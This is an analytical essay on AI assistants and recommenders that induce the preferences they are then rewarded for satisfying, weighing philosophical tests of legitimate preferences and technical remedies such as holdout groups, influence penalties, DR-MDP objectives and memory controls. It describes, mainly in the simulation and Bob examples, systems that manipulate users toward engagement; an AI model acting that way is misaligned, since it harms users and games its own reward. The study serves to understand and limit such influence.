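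A writer's choices between pairs of replies express local preferences. A reward model fitted to those choices has no direct information about the writer's global preferences, such as whether they want to become someone who can't work without praise.

Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, doubts that Parfit's example works. Parfit believes that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it, so by his own theory an injection you want while having it must be pleasant, which the example rules out. And if the injection is pleasant and harmless, the case is like one in which a friend introduces you to a food that you come to crave every day and can always get. Heathwood also thinks the word "addiction" misleads us into assuming something bad is going on. He compares the wish not to be an addict to the guilt that someone with a severe religious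 upbringing feels about innocent pleasures.

This is a good reply for harmless cravings, and it greatly weakens the example as an argument for global preferences. But it may not work for the assistant. If the writer mainly wants to write better, and encouragement makes them revise less, the new desire works against that goal. The writer may also lose access to the encouragement, for example if the company changes the model.

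Parfit's case also shows that satisfying a desire can be right even if creating it was wrong. Once you are addicted, withholding the drug would hurt you, so whoever addicted you ought to keep supplying it unless you want to stop. But your satisfaction each morning doesn't show that they benefited you by addicting you.

### Preferences that adapt to the options

Neither argument provides a way to distinguish a taste for literature from a taste for the drug. Philosophers have tried to do this in work on adaptive preferences, which people form in response to the options they have had.

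Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If welfare consists in getting what you want, the fox loses nothing by going without them. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so Elster asks how his preference could justify keeping them from him. Elster calls a preference adaptive if the lack of an option has made the person want it less through a process that works "behind his back". He contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their wants to fit their options.

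Elster identifies two problems with judging actions by whether they satisfy people's preferences. It seems wrong to count satisfying an adapted preference in the usual way. And if people adapted to everything, any action would satisfy them, so we couldn't use their satisfaction to decide what to do. Wei and colleagues' feedback loop comes close to the second problem. The writer ended up satisfied with whichever style had the early lead, so that satisfaction gives the company no reason to choose one starting mix over the other.

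If an assistant stops offering useful criticism and the writer gradually decides that criticism was never worth having, Elster's test classes the new preference as sour grapes. The test doesn't cover an assistant that still offers excellent criticism but has made the writer dislike reading it, because the writer's options haven't shrunk. We need another account for tastes that a system shapes directly.

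The test also counts too many preferences as defective if we apply it strictly. Everyone has limited options, and few people deliberately choose their tastes in food or music. Someone who never seriously wanted to be a concert pianist, partly because their town had no piano teacher, hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Elster needs a further reason why an unconscious process makes a preference defective.

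### Influences that work only while hidden

Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, offers such a reason. He uses "authentic" for the preferences whose satisfaction makes our lives go well, and argues that a preference is authentic if and only if it has no covert explanation. An explanation is covert if it can be the right explanation only while hidden from the person. An explanation they merely haven't noticed doesn't count.

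The philosopher Roger Crisp describes a cinema that flashes single frames of ice-cream advertisements during a film. The audience leaves wanting ice cream and thinks this is because ice cream is delicious. If they learned about the frames, they might look for another reason to want it or disown the desire. Either way, they would no longer sincerely hold a preference explained only by the frames. By contrast, someone who loves meatloaf because a parent made it well can know this and still love it for that reason.

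The fox's preference also has a covert explanation, because he can't sincerely believe that the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because he can't reach them. Colburn's account therefore explains what is wrong in Elster's case and extends to tastes that a system shapes directly, without ruling out most ordinary tastes.

Colburn's test is harder to apply to an assistant than to a cinema. In the writing experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, warning people about a slanted assistant didn't reduce its effect on their opinions. The influence may not have depended on being hidden, in which case it wasn't covert. But people may also hear a general warning and still not believe that the slant explains their own opinion. A company therefore can't make an influence acceptable under the test just by announcing it.

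In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) argues that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed through covert influence. Someone might buy a novel because of a hidden advertisement and come to love the author. It would be strange to say that the author's later books don't benefit this reader. Colburn could respond that the reader's experience of the novel has replaced the advertisement as the explanation for the preference. This seems right, but the test then depends on what sustains a preference now, which may be hard to separate from what started it when a person talks to the same assistant every day.

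### What the person would accept

John Christman's account leaves more to the person's own judgment. Its central condition, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, is that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they paid attention to how it developed and didn't resist that development, or wouldn't have resisted it had they paid attention. Christman adds conditions to exclude people who went along only because something had impaired their ability to reflect. His later version asks whether the person would feel alienated from the desire after sustained reflection on its history.

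This fits many ordinary judgments. A student who comes to love poetry through a good teacher would usually be happy to watch a recording of how it happened, but the writer might not be happy to watch an assistant treat one request for gentleness as permanent.

However, an influence that works in small steps can pass this test too easily. In the feedback-loop example, the first change in the writer's taste raised the chance of choosing encouragement over criticism from 50% to about 51%, which hardly anyone would resist. After twelve rounds, the chance was above 70%. A writer who would have rejected the whole change might have accepted every step, especially since they would judge each one with tastes that the previous steps had altered. Asking the writer to judge the whole history is a stricter test, but by then that history has already shaped the tastes they would use to judge it.

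Bruckner has also defended many adaptive preferences as fully rational. He thinks people generally have a reason to pursue what they prefer, even when their options shaped the preference. He judges whether an adaptive preference is good or bad by the person's own appraisal of it. If someone gives up on one career, comes to prefer another, and endorses that preference on reflection, we shouldn't treat the new preference as defective merely because the first career was out of reach.

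Bruckner acknowledges that a test of reflective endorsement needs a better account of reflection, since people can reflectively endorse irrational preferences. But requiring them to know everything about the alternatives would be too demanding.

### What the preference does to a life

Some philosophers think we should judge a preference mainly by whether it is good for the person. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. She proposes a list of central human capabilities that governments should secure for everyone. She acknowledges that many women haven't wanted some of these things for themselves. In her view, this doesn't remove their claim to them, because traditions of male power have shaped what people want.

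Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing and formed under conditions that don't support such flourishing. The definition also requires us to believe that the person might be persuaded to change the preference by examining it critically and living in better conditions. Khader rejects Elster's view that such preferences must be irrational or unconscious, or must involve downgrading what one can't get. Someone may consciously accept a bad arrangement because every available alternative is worse.

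These accounts cover serious harms that the other tests can miss. A person may fully understand how an assistant led them to give up all their friends, and endorse the result, yet still be missing something essential. But a taste for encouraging feedback is compatible with basic flourishing, so Khader's definition doesn't apply to the writer.

Someone also has to decide what flourishing requires. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) rejects the common practice of erasing people's adaptive attitudes or replacing them with the ones they would have under idealized conditions. If people's own attitudes determine what is good for them, a theorist needs a very good reason to substitute attitudes they don't have.

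### Applying the tests to the writer

In three of the five histories behind the writer's choices (uneven pairing, specialization and the stored note), the writer hadn't yet acquired a new taste. In those cases the company would be wrong about what the writer wants, and it should correct its measurement before asking whether the preference is legitimate.

To compare the tests, we can imagine that each history continues until the writer does want encouragement. With uneven pairing, the writer sees weak examples of criticism and infers that it is rarely useful. With specialization, the writer can no longer get criticism and decides it was never worth having. With the stored note, the writer gets used to taking the top reply and comes to think it is better.

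| History | Elster: did the writer adapt, unaware, to a lost option? | Colburn: does the preference depend on a hidden cause? | Christman: would the writer have resisted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven pairing | Probably not; they drew a reasonable conclusion from a biased sample | Yes, if the belief would collapse once they saw the discarded drafts | Probably |
| Specialization | Yes | Yes | Probably |
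| Changed taste | No; good criticism was always available | Perhaps not; they can know that praise has changed them and still enjoy it | Depends on what they wanted from the assistant |
| Learning | No | No | No |
| Stored note | No; both replies were always on the screen | Yes, if they believe they are choosing on merit | Probably, at least if they never wanted a standing policy |

The tests agree about specialization and learning, although learning gets this result only if the criticism was reasonably good. If the assistant had deliberately written poor criticism, the writer's belief would also depend on a hidden cause.

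The tests differ most over the changed taste, which is the clearest case of an induced preference. It passes Elster's test and may pass Colburn's. Whether it passes Christman's depends on what the writer was hoping for. Someone who signed up to become a better writer would probably have resisted the change, while someone who writes for pleasure might have welcomed it. A company with identical choice records from both would have to ask them what they had hoped for.

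Under Bruckner's test, the preference would be a legitimate target in any of the five histories if the writer endorsed it after suitable reflection. In the cases of uneven pairing and specialization, we expect many writers would withdraw their endorsement when they learned what they had been missing, but in the case of changed taste there may be no missing fact to learn.

### When the system has also shaped the standards

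One reason to rely on endorsement is that it leaves the decision to the person who has the preference, but an assistant can also influence the standards that person uses to decide. Suppose a writer cares mostly about improving, and the assistant often says that the important thing is to enjoy writing. The writer comes to care mostly about enjoyment and, when asked whether it is good to want encouragement, says yes.

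Even if the writer endorses the new standard, the assistant may have influenced that endorsement too. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman describes a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she weren't so disobedient. That wish is a preference about her other preferences, but it seems less her own than her reluctance to wash the dishes. So a preference doesn't gain authority simply because it is about other preferences.

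Parfit raises a related problem with a choice between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. Suppose you stay at home and never regret it, but you would never have regretted the party either. If a lack of regret showed that you had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other. Likewise, the writer may be glad to have used the encouraging assistant but would also have been glad to have used an even-handed one, so being glad doesn't show which assistant was better.

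Parfit proposes comparing how strong the preferences would be in each alternative. If you would be only mildly glad about the party but very glad about *King Lear*, then *King Lear* gives you the better evening. This is reasonable in principle, but we can't make this comparison from pairwise choices, because the overall level of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary in each state of the user.

Relying on the standards the writer had in January doesn't solve the problem either. Heathwood gives the example of someone who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it. If we judge only by their existing desires, their usual, barely exciting meal would be better for them. An assistant that always deferred to the writer's January standards would similarly prevent them from learning anything those standards didn't already favor, which is a form of reward lock-in.

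A writer's endorsement of encouragement can be much weaker evidence that it serves them well if the assistant has shifted their standards. Suppose we start with even odds that encouragement serves the writer well. If the assistant hasn't affected their standards, suppose they would endorse encouragement 90% of the time when it serves them well and 20% of the time when it doesn't. An endorsement then raises the probability that it serves them well from 50% to 82%. If the assistant has shifted their standards so that they endorse it 98% of the time in the good case and 80% in the bad one, an endorsement raises the probability to only 55%.

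Rejection is still informative after the writer's standards have shifted. The writer then rejects encouragement 2% of the time when it serves them well and 20% of the time when it doesn't, so a rejection lowers the probability that it serves them well to about 9%, compared with 11% if their standards had not shifted. This fits the ratings of Claude that Sharma and colleagues studied, which reflected regret but not false beliefs. When a system has influenced someone, their regret is good evidence that something went wrong, but their contentment is weaker evidence that nothing did.

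This calculation assumes that what serves the writer well can differ from what the writer's present standards favor. A strict subjectivist would deny that. If welfare is whatever a person now endorses, then the assistant changed what is good for the writer when it changed the writer's standards, and the writer's endorsement can't be mistaken. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to give some weight to the person's earlier attitudes, to what the person would want under other conditions, or to things that are good for people regardless of what they want.

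Assistants rarely supply all of a person's standards. A writer, for example, has also read books, received comments from other people, and perhaps seen which stories attract readers. The writer's endorsement of an induced preference is stronger evidence that the preference is legitimate when it rests on these experiences than when it repeats what the assistant said. Endorsement can therefore count as evidence of legitimacy, but it isn't enough on its own.

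### What writers on AI have proposed

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six things an AI system could be aligned with: a person's instructions, their intentions, their revealed preferences, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and what the system morally ought to do according to an individual's or society's values.

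Gabriel gives three reasons why revealed preferences lack authority. People want things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should behave, and their preferences are adaptive. On the last point, he cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people who have had few opportunities may become reconciled to deprivation. An AI system that serves their preferences could therefore perpetuate discrimination. Gabriel is discussing preferences that society has shaped, but his argument is at least as strong when the AI system itself has shaped them.

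Targeting informed preferences would help with some of the writer's histories. A writer who knew about the discarded drafts would probably want to see them, so information would correct the effect of uneven pairing. But it might not reverse a changed taste, since the writer could know everything about the last three months and still want praise. As Gabriel notes, full information and good reasoning are compatible with almost any goal.

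Gabriel finds interests a more promising basis, and thinks AI generally shouldn't act against them. But interests don't settle conflicts between people or include everything people care about. He therefore favors principles that combine a person's directions with objective limits, and wants society to choose these principles fairly, because people reasonably disagree about values. Such principles could let an AI refuse to serve a destructive preference, but they give little guidance about a writer who has come to enjoy praise.

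*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often for a particular situation. A writer choosing between two replies may value both enjoyment and improvement, and the choice depends on how well each reply seems to serve those values and how the writer weighs them at that moment. The choice is therefore evidence of what the writer values, but satisfying the preference it reveals is not a goal in itself.

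This helps explain why the same 8 choices in 10 can call for different responses. If the writer has learned that encouragement leads to better stories, their values haven't changed, and encouragement serves those values. If encouragement has only become more comfortable, it may now conflict with their wish to improve. When a preference changes without a matching reason, the system should at least find out more.

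Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that it is unclear what it means to align a system with someone's preferences when those preferences change or conflict across contexts. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should meet the normative standards for a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. For example, we expect a good editor to point out a serious plot flaw even to a client who has come to enjoy praise.

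Their proposal avoids measuring the system's success by its own influence. However, an assistant can change people's values too, and people disagree about what a good assistant does. A good editor, a good friend and a good writing teacher would respond differently to the same draft. The proposal also depends on who takes part in the negotiation, since a company might prefer a standard that keeps its customers coming back.

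The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann has pointed out that AI can err either by causing illegitimate changes in people's values or by preventing legitimate ones. An assistant therefore should not always try to leave its users' values as it found them. If the writer came to prefer criticism because the assistant's critical replies had taught them what was wrong with their stories, the assistant would have induced that preference too, but serving it would be legitimate.

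Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue more generally, in *Like It or Not*, that research on recommender systems has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. Researchers usually describe a recommender as estimating what users prefer and then recommending good items for them. This justifies the system by its benefits to users, and treats satisfying their preferences as the benefit. But most of the research, they argue, doesn't specify which preferences matter for welfare, and the field relies on outdated economic theories.

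The same criticism applies to personalized reward models. Suppose a company reports that its model predicts 75% of users' choices. To infer that users are better off, the company has to assume that the choices reflect their preferences and that satisfying those preferences benefits them. The five histories cast doubt on the first assumption, and Parfit's drug case on the second. Khosrowi and Beck don't claim that recommenders never help anyone, and an assistant might clearly help a writer finish a novel. But to show that it did, the company would need evidence about the novel or the writer in addition to the model's accuracy.

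### The case for serving present preferences

The obvious objection is that this is paternalistic, because it overrides people's choices for their own good. The writer is an adult who wants encouragement. A company that withheld it because its philosophers or engineers considered the taste inauthentic would show the writer very little respect. It would also give itself the power to decide which of a person's desires are real. Hayek had a similar complaint about Galbraith, whose argument he thought would justify forcing people to spend their income on purposes Galbraith approved of.

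The more preferences a test excludes, the more it risks justifying interference with people's choices. Almost everyone's preferences have adapted to something. If adaptation alone deprived preferences of authority, little would protect anyone's choices from interference. People with limited opportunities would be especially exposed, since their preferences would be the easiest to dismiss.

Heathwood offers the most developed defense of counting present desires however a person came to have them. In one example, an eccentric billionaire offers you a new life in a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends and a career you don't want. You can never return to your old life, but a "complacency pill" will gradually make you want the new one. The new life will then fulfill far more of your desires than your present life would if you kept it. Heathwood believes that you would be better off accepting.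 Judging the new life by your present desires has the odd result that it is worse for you if you refuse it but better if you accept.

Even so, Heathwood says he wouldn't take the pill, and doubts that refusing it is irrational. A person can reasonably refuse to let someone give them new desires, even if satisfying those desires would make them better off. An AI assistant that changes what people want without asking takes away their chance to refuse. We can object to this and still accept that the writer's new taste counts toward their welfare once they have it.

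Refusing to serve the new taste would also influence the writer. If the assistant switched to frequent criticism to undo the effect of its earlier praise, it would again be shaping the writer's taste without permission, this time toward what the company considered healthy. The writer might also give up the novel. The assistant can't stay neutral either, because every reply has some tone.

These are strong reasons to respect explicit requests. If the writer asks for an encouraging reply today, the assistant should normally provide one, even if its own earlier replies made the writer want it. The charge of paternalism is weaker when the writer hasn't made a request and the reward model has only inferred a standing preference. A company that doesn't treat the induced 0.98 as a reason for more encouragement is declining to draw an inference in its own favor, without overriding anything the writer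 asked for.

This is why the origin of a preference can matter even if it makes no difference to the writer's welfare. A human editor who meets the writer in April can reasonably take the writer's taste for encouragement as given, but counting satisfaction of that taste as success for the assistant would reward it for having created the taste. The editor and the assistant could therefore owe the writer the same gentle reply today, but only the editor could honestly cite the writer's satisfaction as evidence of having served them well all along.

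How far the company should go beyond that depends on what is at stake. For a hobbyist who has come to enjoy praise, the possible harm is small, and the company should be very reluctant to second-guess them. It has more reason to intervene with someone like Bob, whom a system turned into a conspiracy theorist against his earlier wishes, or with a user who is giving up their friends for a chatbot. Even then, a user who can explain their choice using things the system didn't teach them has a good claim to be taken at their word.

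## What can designers do about preferences their system induced?

A company that doesn't want to treat the induced 0.98 as a reason for more encouragement first has to detect it. The writer's choices show only the total of 1.39. Some ways of learning more require giving users worse replies or withholding a feature just to measure the difference.

### Detecting an induced preference

The simplest method is to randomize a small share of what the writer sees. In one comparison out of ten, the assistant could show, in random order, an encouraging and a critical draft that blind raters consider equally good. If the writer still picks encouragement 8 times in 10, the preference doesn't depend on weak criticism or on which draft comes first, so it must come from what the writer likes or believes. If the share drops to 5 in 10, there was no preference to explain. But a writer who compares ten pairs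 a week will need 50 weeks to judge 50 randomized pairs, and the estimate will still have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

A company can also correct for exposure in the rest of the record if the system logs how likely it was to show each kind of reply. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the writer saw a strong critical draft 10 times and a weak one 90 times, and chose encouragement over the strong drafts 5 times and over the weak ones 75 times. The writer then chose encouragement in 80% of comparisons. Weighting each comparison by one divided by the chance of showing that kind of draft makes strong and weak criticism count equally, which lowers the share to 67%. This corrected figure is imprecise because half its weight comes from only ten comparisons. No weighting can help if the assistant never showed a strong critical draft.

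Neither method shows what the writer would have wanted after three months with a different assistant. For that, a company needs a holdout group, a random sample of new users who get an assistant without personalization. After three months, everyone makes the same test comparisons. With one test choice per person, the company would need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the induced 0.98, the difference between choosing encouragement 80% and 60% of the time. Detecting a difference between 52% and 50% would take nearly 10,000 people in each group. The users have to be new because the effects of personalization may persist in existing users after the company switches it off, as the experiment on X's feed suggested.

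A holdout measures only the effect of what the company withholds. Kirk and colleagues found that an assistant's general manner changed people more than its memory did. If the unpersonalized assistant is effusive too, writers in the holdout group might end up choosing encouragement 75% of the time, a gap of 1.10. The comparison would then detect only 0.29 of the 0.98 shift, because the other 0.69 occurs in both groups. If separate assistants drive writers to opposite extremes, those shifts can cancel out in the average, so a company should also compare how much preferences vary within each group.

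Companies could also record where each memory entry came from when the system writes it. Outsiders have had to guess the source from the wording of users' messages. Zaman and Hoque, for example, counted near-matches to phrases like "remember this" as well as exact ones, to allow for typos. They required 80% similarity after checking 200 messages, because a looser threshold counted "do you remember the news?" as a command and a stricter one missed obvious misspellings. Storing each entry's date, its author and the message that prompted it would make this guessing unnecessary, with almost no extra work.

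*MemoSync* (2026), a tool for programmers who work with coding agents, also tracks how each memory entry affects the agent. After a task, a separate run of the agent reviews the exchange and adds one of four verdicts to each entry's history: the agent violated it, it shaped what the agent did, it didn't apply, or it had no visible effect. In a writing assistant, such a history would show which choices the writer made after the note "prefers encouragement" had shaped the replies, and the system could exclude those choices when it next checks the note. The verdicts are a language model's judgments, so they are weaker evidence than comparing answers to the same question with memory on and off, as the election audit did.

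A log can correctly record that a user asked for something without showing whether the system caused that preference. For example, a user may type "always be encouraging" after three months of praise from the system.

### Predicting a shift before release

All these methods detect a change in someone's preferences after it has happened. In their 2022 work on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues tried to predict such changes before a system is released and train the system to avoid them.

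Researchers have used simulated users to forecast how a new recommender would change people's preferences. They represent a user's preferences at time t as a vector uₜ and an item as a vector x, and the user's engagement with the item is uₜ · x. They train a neural network to estimate each user's next preferences from records of what past users saw and chose. Nobody can observe those preferences, so the researchers assume a formula for how preferences lead to choices, and train the network until the choices it predicts match the real ones. To test a new recommender, they let it show items to a simulated user, draw a choice from the network's estimate, add that choice to the user's history, and repeat. They base the forecast on many such runs.

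The penalty uses two reference points: the user's initial preferences, u₀, and the preferences the same user would develop under random recommendations, uₜʳ. If r(u) is the user's engagement with the item they picked, scored by preferences u, then training maximizes the expected total of

r(uₜ) + ν₁ · r(u₀) + ν₂ · r(uₜʳ)

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of the reference points. In the experiments all three terms counted equally. A recommender therefore loses reward if it makes users want things that they would otherwise have had no use for.

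Carroll and colleagues first tested this on simulated users whose dynamics they knew exactly. They compared recommenders trained over a long horizon with myopic ones.

| Recommender | Score by the preferences users end up having | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
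| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |

The unpenalized long-horizon system scores highest when users rate it as they go along, but what it gave them had no value by the preferences they started with. The penalty lowered the first score by about 30% and greatly raised the other two. The penalized system also has a much higher total across the three columns, but the researchers trained it to maximize that total, so the useful finding is how little engagement it lost.

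The simulation made influence easy to find. Its users tend to adopt preferences that suit the content they expect to see. The researchers also placed two attractors in the space of possible preferences, which are regions where users choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more reward. They acknowledge choosing a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate. The simulated users also had beliefs only about upcoming content, though real preferences depend on beliefs about the world too.

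A company wouldn't know its users' true dynamics and would have to rely on the learned model, which was too optimistic about the unpenalized long-horizon system. The model's estimate was 1.28 by initial preferences, when the true figure was −0.08, and 2.05 by preferences under random recommendations, when the true figure was −1.09. A company that approved any system with positive scores would have released it. The model still ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized one. Under the true dynamics, a penalized system trained entirely on simulated users also scored a total of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for its unpenalized counterpart. So the method seems more useful for comparing candidate systems than for certifying one as safe.

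For the writer, the three terms would be the current gap of 1.39, the initial gap of 0, and the gap of 0.41 that would have developed with an even-handed assistant. Their average is 0.60, which still favors encouragement, so an assistant choosing between two equally useful replies would still send the encouraging one. With the penalty, however, it would send the critical reply if that reply's advantage in usefulness exceeded 0.60, instead of 1.39.

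### Four objectives that limit influence

The penalty combines several answers to the question of whose preferences count. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper on DR-MDPs examines such answers separately, and four of its eight objectives are meant to limit influence. Below, R_θ is the user's reward function in cognitive state θ, π is the system's policy, π₀ is a policy of doing nothing, and each sum runs over the steps of the interaction.

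The natural-shifts objective scores each step by the reward functions the person would have had without the system:

maximize E[ Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π₀) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

If the writer would have reached 0.41 without the assistant, this objective uses 0.41, however much they now enjoy praise. It allows for the ordinary growth that freezing the initial preferences would block. But it doesn't count growth the assistant causes, so a writer who learned from the assistant to value criticism would keep getting replies suited to someone who hadn't. It can also still push Parfit's would-be poet into a life he hates, because he would keep his ambition if nobody intervened.

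Constrained real-time reward uses the person's actual preferences at each moment, but allows only policies that leave the course of those preferences as it would have been:

maximize E[ Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], subject to P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π₀)

This rules out influence by definition, but it also rules out almost everything else, since any reply worth reading might change what the reader thinks. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this objective.

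A privileged reward function avoids the comparison with inaction. The designer picks one state θ* as the right one to judge from and uses it throughout:

maximize E[ Σₜ R_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

For example, θ* could be the writer without their cognitive biases, or the writer with more knowledge. Nothing in the mathematics helps designers choose θ*, so they face the same dispute about which preferences are legitimate. Even if they choose correctly, the person may not stay in that state. If θ* is the state in which the poet wants to write, the system will again move him out of it.

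Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective, ParetoUD, as a way to permit good influence without defining it. Let EU_θ(π) be the total reward that policy π would earn on average if the person judged every step from state θ. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ in Θ

Every version of the person must find the system at least as good as having no system. Among the policies that meet this condition, ParetoUD picks one for which no other qualifying policy would be better for one version without being worse for another.

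Bob's case shows why this so often leads to inaction. Over ten steps, natural Bob gives doing nothing a score of 100. He gives a policy that shows him a single conspiracy theory −100 + 90 = −10, so that policy fails, as does every policy that shows him more. Influenced Bob gives doing nothing a score of −1,000, but that score can't rule it out, because doing nothing is the standard that other policies have to meet.

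The set Θ also contains every state that some policy could produce, even if the policy under review never would. Suppose an assistant that gives balanced feedback would please both the writer who likes praise and the writer who likes criticism. If a manipulative assistant could turn the same person into someone who despises all help with writing, that possible person's objection would be enough for the balanced assistant to fail the test. Carroll and colleagues accept that the test may be too restrictive. If only inaction passes, they suggest asking whether to build the system at all.

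An advantage of all the formulas over the plain real-time objective is that none of them rewards a system for making its user more approving in general. Adding 20 points to every score a changed user gives would raise the total equally for every permitted policy, so the best policy would stay the same.

### Choosing a baseline for someone who already uses AI

All but the privileged reward function depend on π₀, and for a writing assistant the choice of π₀ can determine the result. Suppose the writer would choose encouragement 7 times in 10 after three months with no assistant, 6 times with an even-handed one, and 4 times with a demanding human editor. Subtracting the log-odds of each from the 1.39 gives an induced preference of 0.54, 0.98 or 1.79. Each comparison is reasonable, so a company could pick the one that gave the result it wanted.

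Random recommendations, which represent inaction in the recommender simulations, aren't neutral either. Under them, the simulated users' preferences drifted toward the region opposite the one the trained recommenders favored.

The problem is harder for someone who has used AI for years. Taking the assistant away from this writer would show how they cope with losing it, but not who they would have become without it. Even without an assistant, they might have friends who use AI to draft comments on the novel. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define, and conclude that designers should be more cautious about influence when it is hard to define. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't give a company a number to compare with.

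Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that the baseline should depend on the setting. For an educational system, they suggest, it might be a human tutor. They also point out that no intervention is a poor baseline when a person's existing path is harmful, as with addiction, because a helpful system would have to lead the person away from that path.

The easiest baseline for a company is the previous version of its own product, since it already compares versions before release. But this can conceal a large total change. If the company lets each release shift writers by at most 0.1 relative to the one before, ten releases could move them by 1.0 without any release failing the test. Keeping a small group on one old version as a fixed baseline would reveal the total change, though that group would have to use an increasingly outdated assistant. A company could also report the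 induced change against two or three baselines to show readers how much the result depends on the choice of baseline.

### Budgets for influence, and outside data

Kanwal and Tran accept that any assistant will change its users and propose to limit by how much. If θₜ is the user's preference state at time t, the system's influence is the distance d between what we should expect under its policy and under the baseline:

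Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] )

A policy is acceptable only if the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period stays within a budget B and no single Δ(t) exceeds a cap δ. Unlike ParetoUD, this rule allows ordinary help. It also lets designers start with a small budget where they understand the effects poorly.

The rule doesn't quite do what Kanwal and Tran intend. They describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ(t) is the user's total distance from the baseline at time t, so capping it limits how far the user moves, not how quickly. The budget has a related flaw. Suppose the writer's induced gap grows in equal steps to 0.98 over three months and then stays there. The monthly distances are 0.33, 0.65 and 0.98, which sum to 1.96. Two months later the sum has reached 3.92, although the writer's taste hasn't moved. With B = 3, an assistant that had stopped influencing the writer would still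 break the rule in the fifth month. Limiting the monthly change in Δ would come closer to the stated aim.

Comparing only expected preferences with the baseline can also miss large changes. If an assistant is equally likely to push the writer toward wanting only praise or only criticism, the two shifts can average out so that the expected preferences match the baseline exactly. Comparing the full range of likely outcomes with the baseline would catch this. Kanwal and Tran describe the framework as a starting point and leave others to choose the distance measure, budget, cap and baseline.

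The bound is one of five constraints in their proposal. Another, which they call epistemic integrity, may be easier to apply. Under it, a system shouldn't increase a user's factual errors about matters that affect their preferences. A writer who has seen only weak criticism, and concludes that criticism rarely helps, has acquired such an error. The company can correct it by showing the writer the better drafts, and doesn't need to know what the writer would have wanted without the assistant.

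Designers can mix in outside data without estimating the system's influence on users. Wei and colleagues proved that enough of this reference data prevents the feedback loop from locking in, and in the two-style example a third was enough. But the method can't distinguish an induced taste from one the person has always had. If a third of the training data is evenly split between the two styles, the writer's 80% becomes 70%, and the fitted gap falls from 1.39 to 0.85. Another writer who has loved encouragement since childhood, and also chooses it 8 times in 10, gets the same correction.

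Outside data drawn from other people's choices pulls each user toward the average, which undoes part of the personalization. If those people use the same assistant, it may have influenced their choices too. The user's own early choices avoid both problems, but giving them a permanent weight is a mild form of reward lock-in. Outside data is therefore better for protecting against extremes than for recovering what a particular person would have wanted.

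### What users can inspect and reset

Since a company can't easily tell which preferences it induced, it might let users decide what to do about them. The main assistants now offer some control over memory. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can correct or delete the summary of their memories, and can turn memory off. A reply may also come with a list of the past chats, saved memories or files that contributed to it, and users can sometimes mark a source as not relevant. OpenAI says the summary may leave things out and the list may not include every factor behind a reply.

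ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces how often it brings a subject up, but keeps the original source. To remove a saved memory completely, the user has to delete both the memory and the chat where it first came up, then check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. Turning memory off leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. If a writer deletes "prefers encouragement" but keeps the conversation about the bad evening, the system could infer the same preference again.

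Claude now updates its memory during conversations without waiting for a request. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, users can read, edit or delete each of the short files that store its memories. The feature is on by default, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. Users who turn it off can either reset it, which permanently deletes all memories, or pause it, which keeps them but stops Claude from using or adding to them.

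The pause would let the writer see what feedback looks like without the note, without losing anything useful. But Anthropic also says that conversations from the pause won't enter memory later. If the writer discovers in those weeks that they like criticism, Claude will still return to the old note when memory resumes, unless the writer edits it.

Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes similar controls for finding, editing and deleting information that users have asked the Gemini assistant to save. To remove something Gemini has remembered from conversations, users should delete all chats that contain the information, according to another Google help page.

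These controls are useful for correcting mistakes. A ChatGPT user can also run a small version of the election audit by giving the same draft to an ordinary chat and to a temporary one with personalization off. Comparing the replies gives a rough idea of memory's effect, though ChatGPT's answers also vary by chance. But a reset changes only the system, so the writer who has come to enjoy praise will still enjoy it and may soon teach the reset assistant the same preference.

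OpenAI's published tests don't address this problem. When it announced its new memory system, OpenAI said it evaluates whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences, and stays current as time passes. An assistant that had created a preference and then followed it would do well on all three. The closest published studies with a company's involvement are the 28-day ChatGPT experiment, which measured whether people came to prefer talking to an AI, and Anthropic's study of conversations that could distort users' beliefs or values. Both were research projects, not regular checks on how a deployed assistant affects its users' preferences. Companies may run such checks without publishing them.

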